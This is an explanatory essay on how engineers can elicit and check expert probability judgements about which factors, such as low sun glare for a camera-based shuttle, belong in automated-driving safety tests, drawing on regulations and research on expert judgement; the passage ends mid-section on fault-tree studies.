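# Eliciting expert probability judgements about which factors matter in safety testing

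## Factors, test cases and relevance

A safety test runs an automated system under chosen conditions and counts how often it fails. The system can meet far more conditions in service than anyone can test, so someone, usually an engineer or a small group of engineers, has to judge beforehand which ones are likely to matter. Often the only record of that judgement is a list of conditions in a test plan. Expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, turns the judgement into numbers that other people can check against results, combine and correct. The problem arises for any system tested for safety, but most of the worked cases come from automated driving because regulators and standards bodies in that field have written down much of the practice.

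A driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a town centre, for example, has to detect pedestrians and stop for them, and it relies mostly on cameras. On clear winter mornings, one stretch of its route runs straight towards the sun. Its testers have to decide whether to include low sun as a factor in the tests. Testing alone can't settle this, since a programme that never varies the sun yields no results about it. The testers therefore have to decide beforehand, based on what someone believes about cameras, glare and pedestrians.

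A factor is a condition that a test can vary, such as low sun, rain or a pedestrian's clothing. A test case is one fully specified run, with a value for every chosen factor and a criterion for passing. In one test case, the shuttle might be travelling at 20 km/h on a dry road, with the sun directly ahead and ten degrees above the horizon, when a pedestrian in a pale coat steps out from the left. The shuttle passes if it stops without touching the pedestrian.

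A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, a domain can include limits on environment, geography and time of day. The shuttle's makers can therefore avoid testing it in low sun by keeping it in the depot whenever the sun is low. If they want it to run on winter mornings, low sun is part of the domain, and they still have to decide whether it is a relevant factor for testing.

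A triggering condition makes a system behave unsafely although no part of it is broken. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of glare that makes the camera software miss an object. If the software misses the object for a single frame, the software that tracks objects over time will very likely fill the gap. If it misses the object for longer, the vehicle may fail to brake for a pedestrian, but this causes harm only if the pedestrian is close and in the way. An expert who says that low sun "causes failures" could mean any of these stages, and their probabilities differ greatly. Here, a failure means that the shuttle does not detect a pedestrian in time to stop.

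Exposure is the share of real operation in which a factor is present. On a fixed route, an engineer can work out much of it from the timetable, the compass bearing of each street and the weather records. Sun glare, for example, requires the sun to be low, unclouded and in front of the camera at the same time, which happens far less often than low sun alone.

### Why every test programme leaves things out

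Suppose the engineers list 20 factors and allow each of them four values: four heights of the sun, four intensities of rain, four kinds of clothing and so on. The number of different combinations is 4 multiplied by itself 20 times:

4^20 = 1,099,511,627,776

That is about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that finished one run every second would need some 35,000 years. If the engineers vary only five of the factors, they need 4^5 = 1,024 runs, and the same simulator finishes in 17 minutes. The saving comes from holding the other 15 factors still, each at a value that somebody picked, and the results then hold for those values. (Harm from a factor that never made the list at all is a separate problem.)

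Driving until every situation has occurred is impractical. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, put the distance needed for enough statistical evidence in the order of billions of kilometres. This is why the industry turned to scenario-based testing, in which engineers choose situations and stage them in a simulator, on a track or on the road. Better sampling also helps. Engineers can draw combinations at random, or make sure that every pair of values occurs together at least once. Both methods require someone to list the factors and their values first.

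Even four values per factor may be too few, because the engineers cannot safely test a few heights of the sun and assume that the shuttle behaves similarly in between. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that scenario-based testing often makes this assumption, although the machine-learning software that interprets camera images is prone to errors after minor changes of input.

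### Three meanings of "relevant"

Engineers can agree on a list of relevant factors and still disagree about what the tests will find, because they may mean different things by "relevant". One who calls low sun relevant may mean that it makes the shuttle fail to detect more pedestrians. Another may mean that the shuttle encounters low sun on every clear morning from November to February. A third may think that low sun has little effect alone but a large effect when combined with other factors.

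Three invented but plausible cases show how different meanings of relevance can rank factors differently. Low sun straight ahead makes the cameras miss many more pedestrians, but the shuttle faces it for perhaps one hour in a hundred. Drizzle falls for a good part of the year but hardly affects detection. A pale coat makes no difference under a grey sky, but in front of a low sun it blends into the washed-out part of the picture, and the shuttle misses a pedestrian it would have detected in a dark coat. Low sun ranks first by effect, while drizzle ranks first by frequency. Tests that vary one factor at a time under an overcast sky would show no effect from the pale coat, and a reasonable engineer would cross clothing off the list.

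A factor that greatly raises the failure rate can add fewer failures over a year than a weaker factor that is present more often. For example, a factor that doubles the rate but is present for one hour in a thousand adds 0.1 percent to the number of failures, while one that raises the rate by a tenth and is present half the time adds 5 percent.

Which of these to test depends on the purpose of the testing. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) distinguish testing to find defects from testing to estimate how safe a system will be in use. They define relevant scenarios as those that can occur within the design domain and are challenging enough that they might cause a failure, regardless of how often they occur. They are wary of ignoring frequency, however, and cite an old study of large IBM software systems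 in which over 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which appeared on average once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults without making users much safer.

The opposite policy is to choose test values in proportion to how often they occur. Neurohr and colleagues observe that this assumes common scenarios are the ones that matter for the safety argument, and that it can discard a rare combination that ends in a collision. The pale coat in front of the low sun is the kind of combination it would discard.

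It seems best to record effect and exposure separately and multiply them only when someone wants the total. De Gelder and colleagues do something similar for whole scenarios, with one family of measures for how likely a scenario is and another for how dangerous it is. "Relevance" can then mean only how much a factor changes the probability that the system fails, which a formula can express by comparing failure rates with and without the factor. A factor is active if its effect exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. For the shuttle, the threshold is a doubling of the failure rate. If a factor matters only in combination with another, the two interact, and an expert who suspects an interaction should name both factors.

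Whether a factor is relevant in this sense depends on the system being tested. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of the colour of the vehicle in front, which can be left out of the scenario description unless the automated system's response depends on it. Low sun may hardly affect a shuttle that detects pedestrians by lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light. A list of active factors for one vehicle is therefore a guess, though often a good one, about which factors are active for another.

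### Probability as a degree of belief

Before the tests, nobody knows whether low sun is active for this shuttle, but an expert can state how strongly she believes that it is. If she says 70 percent, the number describes her own state of knowledge, not a frequency across many shuttles, because low sun either doubles this one shuttle's failure rate or does not. Her 70 percent means she would be equally happy to win a prize if low sun proves active or to win the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 70 red and 30 white ones. A colleague with other experience can say 40 percent without either of them having made a mistake, and both should revise their numbers when results come in.

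The failure rate is also a probability, but Zhao and colleagues treat it as a long-run frequency, the share of failures in an endless series of scenarios drawn in the proportions of real operation. "A 70 percent probability that low sun at least doubles the failure rate" is therefore a belief about a frequency. It is easily confused with the claim that the shuttle will miss 70 percent of pedestrians in low sun. Zhao and colleagues also explain why such beliefs should be stated carefully. Bayesian methods, which start with a prior belief and revise it as data arrive, can sometimes give enough confidence from limited testing, but their estimates are only as reliable as the prior's representation of what people actually knew beforehand.

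A single probability judgement is hard to prove wrong. If an expert says there is a 70 percent chance that low sun matters and it turns out to be harmless, she had still allowed a 30 percent chance of that. Over many judgements, though, we can check her calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80 percent of the things she called 80 percent likely should happen. If only 60 percent do, she is overconfident, and whoever uses her next estimate can allow for it. But good calibration doesn't guarantee useful advice. An expert who knows that one listed factor in five usually proves active can answer 20 percent every time and be well calibrated, without helping the engineers judge whether low sun is more likely to matter than any other factor.

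### Where expert judgement enters

The choice of factors is the obvious place to use expert judgement. Neurohr and colleagues describe how experts define the phenomena that a test programme will consider, and warn of a gap between the phenomena experts identify and those that are relevant. Systematic methods can control this gap and explicit lists can make it visible, but neither guarantees that experts will identify every relevant phenomenon.

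Experts then use their judgement to set the range of each factor and the steps within it, such as whether "low" means below 10 degrees or below 30. They also decide which combinations to try. Neurohr and colleagues think that people need help from automated analysis with this, because they can't work through enough combinations to explore an open environment exhaustively. Whenever engineers exclude a whole class of scenarios to save effort, they need to justify it.

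Even a large amount of recorded driving does not remove the need for expert judgement. Someone must still decide where and when to record, and Neurohr and colleagues hold that experts must argue that the chosen places represent the design domain. Recordings made only on June afternoons, for example, contain no winter sun. The data-based approach also assumes that the records capture every factor that matters. If an accident database has a field for weather but none for the position of the sun, a collision in blinding glare will be recorded only as happening in "clear" weather.

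In *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), DGITM, the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, compares two ways of choosing scenarios. The first is to generate a very large set by combining descriptors and then extract the most representative or severe cases, which in theory requires considerable mathematical rigour. The second is to rely on expert opinion, which DGITM understands to be the basis for the scenario lists that the US road safety regulator NHTSA published in 2007 and 2018, and for the list in the EU regulation. DGITM writes that the main limitation of expert opinion is probably the difficulty of documenting that the result is representative enough, particularly of the most severe situations.

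### What the standards and the law require

Two international standards are directly relevant to the choice. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is inadequate for the situation. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Zhang and colleagues take their definition of a triggering condition from the preliminary version. Manufacturers who follow the standard have to identify potential triggering conditions, which would include low sun, and evaluate how the system responds to them.

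ISO 34505, published in June 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers the next step, from scenarios to test cases. It applies to automated driving at Level 3 and above, where the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. According to the scope reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, the evaluation criteria include a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, so the standard treats frequency and danger separately. It has clauses on selecting scenarios, prioritising them and comparing executed tests with real-world exposure. An informative annex gives a method for sorting tests by several criteria, as guidance rather than a requirement. Someone still has to supply the values for this sorting, and none of the clause headings concerns how to obtain them from experts or how to check the experts' track record.

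European law comes closest to answering the shuttle question, but it does not specify how much low sun matters for the shuttle's cameras or how many of the engineers' runs should include it. The European Commission requires a fully automated vehicle travelling in town at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h. Its definition of critical scenarios mentions low sunlight glaring cameras. Manufacturers may generate further scenarios from data or expert knowledge, but they must document the method and give evidence for their assumptions. The values they choose for critical scenarios should go beyond those already in a database. The regulation covers shuttles on predefined routes or areas, but only in small series. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type and year only for automated valet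 parking.

Other rules are coming. On 30 July 2026 China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists as applying to new vehicle types from July 2027. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take two legal forms, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, on type approval. Each participating country is expected to start the process of taking all or part of the global technical regulation into its own law, or to tell the forum in writing why it cannot, as the US regulator NHTSA explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries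 of the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

The UN rules leave a good deal to the manufacturer. In March, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, said the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Under such rules, the shuttle's engineers will have no official list to settle whether their tests should vary low sun. They will have to decide and give the approval authority their reasons.

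## Why experts have no objective procedure for judging relevance

Engineers have no formula for whether low sun at least doubles the rate at which the shuttle misses pedestrians. Before the tests, each engineer answers from experience, and if two of them disagree, neither can point to a faulty step in the other's working. They do have a formula for braking distance, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second) and a steady deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the shuttle travels about 3.9 metres while braking. If two engineers get different answers, one of them has made a mistake that the other can find, and they can check the formula with a tape measure on the test track.

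Experts may still judge relevance well without an objective procedure. Chess masters can't write down a procedure for choosing a move, but they reliably beat weaker players. The quality of an engineer's answers depends on whether her experience could have taught her to judge relevance, as thousands of games teach a chess player to choose moves.

### What it takes to learn a judgement

*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) reviews the psychology of expert judgement for people who assess safety-critical products, particularly software. It describes an expert as someone who has met so many problems of one kind that the right solution to a new one comes to mind without much conscious reasoning. Strigini expects experts to be fairly good at spotting design errors, because people are good at noticing cues. He is less confident in their estimates of how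 probable rare events are or how strongly two factors are associated, and judging relevance involves both kinds of estimate.

Strigini argues that a person learning to make this kind of judgement needs a large and fair sample of similar problems, a way to find out the correct answers, and evidence that bears on those answers. Relevance judgements meet all three conditions poorly.

The sample is the hardest to get. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shuttle misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary light and one in 5,000 in low sun, so that low sun is just active, and that one encounter in a hundred happens in low sun. Someone who watched five million encounters would see ten misses in low sun and 495 in other light. To recognise that the rate had doubled, the observer would have to work out that low sun accounted for 1 percent of the encounters and 2 percent of the misses, which nobody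 can do just by watching. Strigini describes engineers making the mistake of blaming a design method after seeing a few defective designs that came from it, without asking how often it produced sound designs or how often other methods led to the same defect. Ten misses in low sun would convince many engineers that low sun matters, but they would still have seen about five if it had no effect.

An engineer could try to collect more cases from other vehicles. But a new system has no settled reference class, which is the set of past cases treated as comparable to it. That set might include camera-based shuttles from other makers, the same shuttle before its makers retrained the detection software, or neither. Strigini raises a similar doubt about safety experts who trained on electro-mechanical equipment and then have to judge software.

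Engineers also seldom learn whether they were right about a factor. If they test low sun, they find out whether it matters, but if they leave it out, they learn nothing more about it unless the shuttle hits someone in glare. Even then, an investigator has to separate the effect of the glare from everything else that was unusual that morning. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem, according to the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter of a handbook on analysis. They get little systematic feedback, and even when an event they foresaw occurs, they usually can't tell whether it happened for the reasons they gave.

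Plentiful feedback can also mislead experts. Strigini describes a study of experienced flight instructors who believed that praising a student for a good performance made the next one worse. Performance varied randomly around a slow improvement, so students tended to do less well after an unusually good performance, whatever the instructor said.

An engineer planning the tests can look at camera images, specifications and the route. A washed-out image is a cue that the detection software may fail, but software and people fail on different images, so the software may work well on one that looks unusable to her. Strigini points out that even a good apprentice can only learn to draw weak conclusions from weak evidence. An engineer who recognised how weak her evidence was would give nearly the same probability for every factor on the list.

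These problems weaken some judgements more than others. Strigini thinks it more reasonable to believe an expert who says that a system will miss a very demanding reliability target than one who says it will meet it, because the pessimist may well have seen such failures. Likewise, an engineer who warns about low sun may have watched a camera fail in it, whereas one who says that clothing makes no difference would need to have seen a great many uneventful encounters with people in different clothing. Engineers can also learn by counting missed detections in recorded video instead of waiting for collisions. Someone who has replayed thousands of hours of labelled video through one combination of camera and software has close to the experience Strigini asks for, at least for that combination.

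### Where an expert's advantage could come from

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, identify three things that could make an expert's estimate of the risk of major accidents more accurate than other people's: information that others lack, an understanding of the causes involved, and a general skill at forecasting.

Rae and Alexander think that private information helps experts very little. In one experiment they cite, insurance underwriters, who saw data on death rates in their daily work, judged death rates in the population only slightly better than lay people did. Even that small advantage disappears in a real risk assessment, because nobody has data on an accident that hasn't happened yet. The experts have too few past events to form a reference class, and they get no feedback from which to learn. Believing that they have special knowledge may even make their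 judgements worse. Rae and Alexander report that experts give narrower ranges than lay people for such estimates without being more accurate.

General forecasting skill seems to exist. Large forecasting competitions have identified "superforecasters", who predict better than other entrants year after year. But the questions were about events in the news, especially politics, and Rae and Alexander point out that the winners may simply have known more about current affairs. Past performance is also the only way to identify such people, and accidents are too rare to provide enough of a track record.

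The remaining possible basis for trusting expert judgement is that experts understand causes. Rae and Alexander quote the physicist Richard Feynman's complaint about NASA's managers that "'Engineering Judgement' just means they're going to make up numbers". Feynman contrasted this with engineering analysis, which he trusted, and Rae and Alexander see some merit in the distinction. When engineers model a fire or the load on a structure, they apply known principles to the present state of a system to work out its future state, and an expert should be better at choosing the model and its inputs. This advantage is greatest when the model needs only a few physical laws from one field, and smallest when it is unclear what belongs in the model. However, they also cite the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who held that a little knowledge of a field improves forecasts and that further expertise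 adds nothing. Rae and Alexander conclude that it is plausible that expert judgement deserves special standing, but only for local causal mechanisms that experts understand well.

An optics engineer who considers the shuttle's camera is on that kind of ground. Sunlight scatters off the glass surfaces and the dust on the lens and spreads a veil of stray light over the picture. To a first approximation the veil adds the same brightness everywhere, which reduces the contrast between a pedestrian and the street. One common measure of contrast is the difference between two brightnesses divided by their sum. If a coat has a brightness of 120 on some scale and the street behind it 80, the contrast is:

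(120 − 80) / (120 + 80) = 0.20

A veil of 300 raises the two values to 420 and 380, and the contrast falls to a quarter of what it was:

(420 − 380) / (420 + 380) = 0.05

The engineer can estimate the size of the veil from the angle of the sun, the lens coating and the condition of the glass, then check the estimate on a bench with a lamp. A second optics engineer would get much the same result.

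Suppose someone now asks the same engineer whether the shuttle will miss the pedestrian at a contrast of 0.05. The detection software is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of settings that its makers adjusted automatically on example images. No physical law relates contrast to missed pedestrians. The answer depends on how many of the example images contained glare, how the camera processes a picture before the network receives it, and what is behind the pedestrian. The engineer will probably have an opinion, but optics doesn't support it, and Rae and Alexander cite evidence that when experts go outside their expertise, they show the same biases as lay people. The answer to "Is low sun active for this shuttle?" depends on both the lens and the network, so an engineer can know a lot about the lens and still not know the answer.

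Rae and Alexander go further. They think that nobody should use expert estimates to measure risk as an objective quantity, and they would rather have experts describe their reasons and uncertainties than produce numbers. If that applied in full to relevance, there would be little point in asking engineers for probabilities. But their argument depends heavily on the absence of outcomes. For instance, they note that the failure rates safety standards set as targets are too low to demonstrate, so the people who estimate them never learn whether they were right. A tester can find out within days whether low sun matters by running the shuttle in a simulator with and without it, so nobody has to take the expert's estimate on trust. The objection still applies to any factor that testers leave out because an expert gave it a low probability.

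### What experts know about their own judgement

Strigini suggests two ways of checking an expert. One is to see whether she has usually been right, over enough cases for the record to be informative. If no such record exists, she may still be able to explain how she used the evidence, so that someone else can check her reasoning. Her standing and self-assurance are a poor substitute for either. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe the correlation between people's claims to expertise and their later performance as modest. Few engineers have kept a record of their relevance judgements, so checking those judgements depends heavily on the engineers' explanations.

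People are not good at explaining their own judgements. In an experiment that the CIA chapter describes, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price rise of 50 securities from figures such as the price/earnings ratio and the dividend yield. They then explained how they had weighted each figure, in enough detail for another person to apply the same rules. A statistical model fitted to each analyst's predictions described how the analyst had weighted the figures more accurately than the analyst's own explanation did. The chapter counts at least eight such studies, in diverse fields, with the same outcome. Experts thought their judgements were more complex than they were, overrating factors that had hardly affected their decisions and underrating how much they had relied on a few. An engineer might sincerely say that she considered the sun's angle, the lens, the route and the season,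 when one alarming video had settled her estimate. A reviewer who approved of her stated reasons would then be approving reasoning that did not produce the estimate.

Relying on a few cues isn't a fault if they are the right ones. According to CogSci Summaries, a site that condenses research papers, Camerer and Johnson concluded in a 1991 review that experts seem to use less information than novices, and to pick different information in different situations. But picking the right information is hard. In *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, Gaeth and Shanteau (1984) found that irrelevant information swayed the judgements of 12 experienced student soil judges. Lectures on the problem barely helped, but interactive training reduced its influence and made the judgements more accurate. The training still seemed to be working when the researchers retested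 five of the judges more than a year later. This is encouraging, although soil judging has right answers to train on.

Shanteau (1992) later argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in stable subjects such as physics. This difference seemed to explain why the two groups had reached different conclusions about experts. On that view, the optics engineer's task resembles physics when she calculates the veil of stray light, but is closer to clinical psychology when she predicts how the network will react.

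Engineers may not overcome these difficulties by studying the system more thoroughly before they make a judgement. The psychologist Paul Slovic tested the value of extra information on horse-race handicappers, who predict results from the horses' records. He gave eight experienced handicappers a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the number of days since its last race. Each chose the five he would most want, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. The handicappers then predicted the first five horses, in order, in 40 disguised past races, making one prediction per race with each amount of information.

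The handicappers' average accuracy did not change with more information. Collins's *Additional information* reports that they picked 17 percent of the winners with both five and 40 variables, in ten-horse races where guessing would give 10 percent. They were well calibrated with five variables, when they expected to be right 19 percent of the time, but they expected 24 percent with ten variables and more than 30 percent with 40. All eight became more confident as the information grew, although three got worse, two got better and three stayed the same. Slovic also had them judge races a second time. In a passage of his 1973 talk that Big Al (2020) transcribed on a blog, he reported that their rankings often changed between the two occasions, and changed more when they had more information.

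Eight people is a small sample, but the CIA chapter reports a similar result from 32 psychologists who read a case file in four instalments and answered 25 questions about the person after each. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly improved. A thick dossier on the shuttle might likewise make its engineers more confident without making them much more accurate. The handicapper study also offers the engineers some encouragement, because the handicappers beat chance using five variables they had chosen themselves, and the next 35 on their lists added nothing they could use.

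### The case for letting experts choose the factors

Dawes (1979) generalizes from this kind of result in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, and argues that people, especially experts, are much better at selecting information than at combining it. If so, experts are good at choosing the factors for a test.

His clearest case is a study of Hodgkin's disease by Einhorn. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time. The features the same doctors had recorded did predict it once a statistical model combined them, so the doctors had identified relevant features but had not combined them well.

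The adding up can be simple. Dawes describes a study in which graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, including test scores and earlier grades. On average, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect. A formula that put the ten measures on a common scale and added them reached 0.60. Formulas with random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each measure counted in the right direction. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) suggests that one reason such crude formulas work is that somebody has already used expertise to choose the variables. Dawes predicted how happy couples were from how often they made love minus how often they argued. Harford points out that a formula based on monthly rainfall in Nigeria would have been just as simple but not very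 good.

For the shuttle, this suggests having the engineers name the factors and say which direction is worse for each, such as a lower sun or heavier rain, but not judge how dangerous a whole test case is. A simple count of adverse conditions would rank the candidate test cases, and the test results would later provide better weights for the factors.

The advice not to trust experts' overall verdicts applies well here, but the claim that experts choose variables well has less support. In Dawes's comparisons, the judges and the formulas used the same variables. The comparisons therefore show that people combine information badly, but not that the variables were the best available, which would have required testing a different list. Exam scores and earlier grades were also familiar predictors of academic success that researchers had already checked against results, whereas the shuttle's engineers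 have to choose factors for a network that is new to everyone.

Dawes also specified that simple addition works when each variable has a "conditionally monotone" relationship with the outcome, meaning that a higher value points towards a higher outcome whatever the values of the other variables. Coat colour doesn't meet this condition, because a pale coat is worse in front of a low sun but a dark coat is worse against a dark street at dusk. An engineer who knows this can replace coat colour with the contrast between coat and background, which has the same direction in both cases. One who doesn't know it will include the wrong variable in the sum. Experts do try to take account of such combinations. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate stocks on 11 factors, and found that for both of them the effect of one factor often depended on the values of others. His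 analysis doesn't show whether they were right to judge that way.

Omitting a factor also has different consequences. A formula for predicting grades becomes somewhat less accurate without a useful variable, and the errors show up when the grades come in. But a test programme that omits a factor produces no failures caused by it, and engineers may mistake the absence of those failures for a sign of safety.

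### How far safety experts disagree

If experience taught people to judge safety well, people with similar experience should roughly agree. Two studies from the car industry measured how much they agree. The studies examined judgements closely related to the relevance of test factors, but not relevance itself.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, studied the ratings that engineers make under ISO 26262, the standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability (how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into one of five levels. The lowest, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and the other four run from A to D, with D the strictest.

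Twelve specialists, seated at three tables of four, rated two events involving a driverless pod: the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod brakes when it should not. The pod was much like the shuttle, with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. The specialists rated both events in each of four 25-minute rounds. After the first and third rounds, the researchers moved people between tables, leaving one moderator at each. Before the third round, they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability. The severity rules, for example, gave a rating for each combination of obstacle type, pod speed and obstacle speed. The specialists could interpret the rules, but the researchers told them not to question whether the rules were valid.

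| Round | Rules | Pod drives into pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, one table thought the risk of hitting a pedestrian needed only ordinary quality management, while the other two put it one step below the strictest level. The rules did not help at first, and no two tables agreed on either event in the third round. By the fourth round, the tables agreed completely about the unwanted braking, and Khastgir and colleagues conclude that rules could make ratings more consistent.

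The evidence that the rules improved agreement is mixed. By the fourth round, the specialists had discussed the same two events three times and changed tables twice, and no group continued without the rules as a comparison. Controllability ratings for both events varied more with the rules than without them. The groups agreed on the braking event partly because of the conversion table, since one group rated its severity higher than the other two did and still arrived at level A. Khastgir and colleagues wrote no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to give the highest rating, but for the collision with a pedestrian, the groups differed more over exposure than over severity or controllability.

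The specialists' comments partly explain this. The researchers had shortened the rules for the workshop and left out details such as whether a collision was head-on or from the side, so each table made different assumptions about the pod and the hazard. Relevance judgements can differ for the same reason if nobody has defined "low" sun.

In *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability of Advanced Driver Assistance*, Galaske, Farid and Bengler compared 19 specialists, BMW employees who had taken part in earlier controllability assessments, with 33 ordinary drivers who had little or no experience of driver assistance systems. Each participant drove in a simulator and met four critical situations twice. In some, the steering assistance suddenly pulled to the right. In others, the car was driving itself while the driver did a task on a screen, and the driver was then warned to take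 over because of an obstacle ahead. After each situation, the driver rated how disturbing it had been.

Galaske and colleagues expected the specialists' ratings to vary less, reasoning that there is only one correct judgement and experts should be nearer to it. The spread of ratings differed significantly between the two groups in only one of the eight situations. With eight tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. The specialists' median rating was higher in all eight situations, although the difference was significant in only three. They may have recognised dangers that the other drivers missed, or people who assess safety for a living may be more cautious. The study had no independent measure of how controllable each situation was, so it can't separate these explanations.

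### Agreement is not accuracy

Khastgir and colleagues set out to improve reliability, the extent to which a procedure gives the same result when people repeat it. They say they did not concentrate on the validity of their rules, meaning whether the results are correct, and leave that to later work. In that work, they plan to ask experts for their views and adjust the rules until the ratings fully converge. But experts can agree on a wrong rating, and revising rules until everyone agrees favours rules that are easy to apply consistently, whether or not they are correct.

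A perfectly reliable rule for the shuttle is easy to write. The engineers could agree to call a weather condition relevant if the national weather service issues public warnings about it. Any two engineers would then produce identical lists, year after year. The lists would include gales and heavy snow, but never low sun on a clear winter morning.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. Rae and Alexander call reliability a prerequisite for accuracy. If an event has a different level in each of three tables, at least two of the tables must be wrong. If the level is the same in all three, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare them with what actually happens. For judgements of relevance, this means comparing them with test results.

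Strigini mentions an experiment that Hynes and Vanmarcke reported in 1976. They asked a number of expert engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before it collapsed. This should have favoured the experts, since it concerned a single loaded structure and ordinary physics, the sort of problem on which Rae and Alexander expect expertise to count. The predictions fell into two clusters, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the range each group had been 95 percent sure of. All the engineers were wrong, even though each had expert colleagues who agreed with them.

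## Drawing up the list of factors

The engineers in the embankment experiment estimated a height, and the collapse showed that they were wrong. But when engineers leave a factor off the list, they never give it a probability, so there is no estimate for a test result to correct. If the shuttle's engineers forget low sun, the tests turn out as they would if the engineers had given it a probability of zero, but nobody has to defend that number. The choice of factors is therefore the first judgement to examine.

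A well-known experiment suggests that experts who receive an incomplete list notice only some of what is missing, which makes omissions more serious.

### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people use a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. They gave college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The students estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by such a failure would be due to each branch. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

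Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures under "all other problems" and another 39 percent under starting, ignition and mischief. If students who saw the tree without those three branches had kept the missing causes in mind, they would have put 46.8 percent under "all other problems", but they put only 14 percent there. The table uses figures from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), and its last column shows how much of the missing probability students moved to "all other problems".

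| Who judged, and what was missing | "Other" on the full tree | Where it should have risen to | Where it rose to | Share of the missing probability that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

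The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing probability to "other" and the students only 16 percent. But the groups of mechanics were small (13 saw the full tree and 16 the short one), and even they did not account for more than half of the missing probability, although they diagnose such failures for a living.

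The students assigned the rest of the missing probability to the branches that remained. Their estimate for the battery rose from 26 to 43 percent, although they had learned nothing new about batteries. A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a short tree also thought a starting failure less likely overall. An incomplete list of factors could likewise lead the shuttle's engineers to overestimate its safety.

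However, the students were dividing up a fixed total. Engineers who judge separately whether each factor is active have no total to divide, so forgetting low sun need not inflate their estimate for rain. They would still have no estimate for low sun.

### Why "other" gets too little

One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples of it come easily to mind. A branch that isn't on the page brings no examples to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. One was ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A corroded battery cable could go under the battery or under "other", so people may file some of the missing causes under the branches they can see. The other was credibility, meaning that people may assume whoever drew the tree included everything important.

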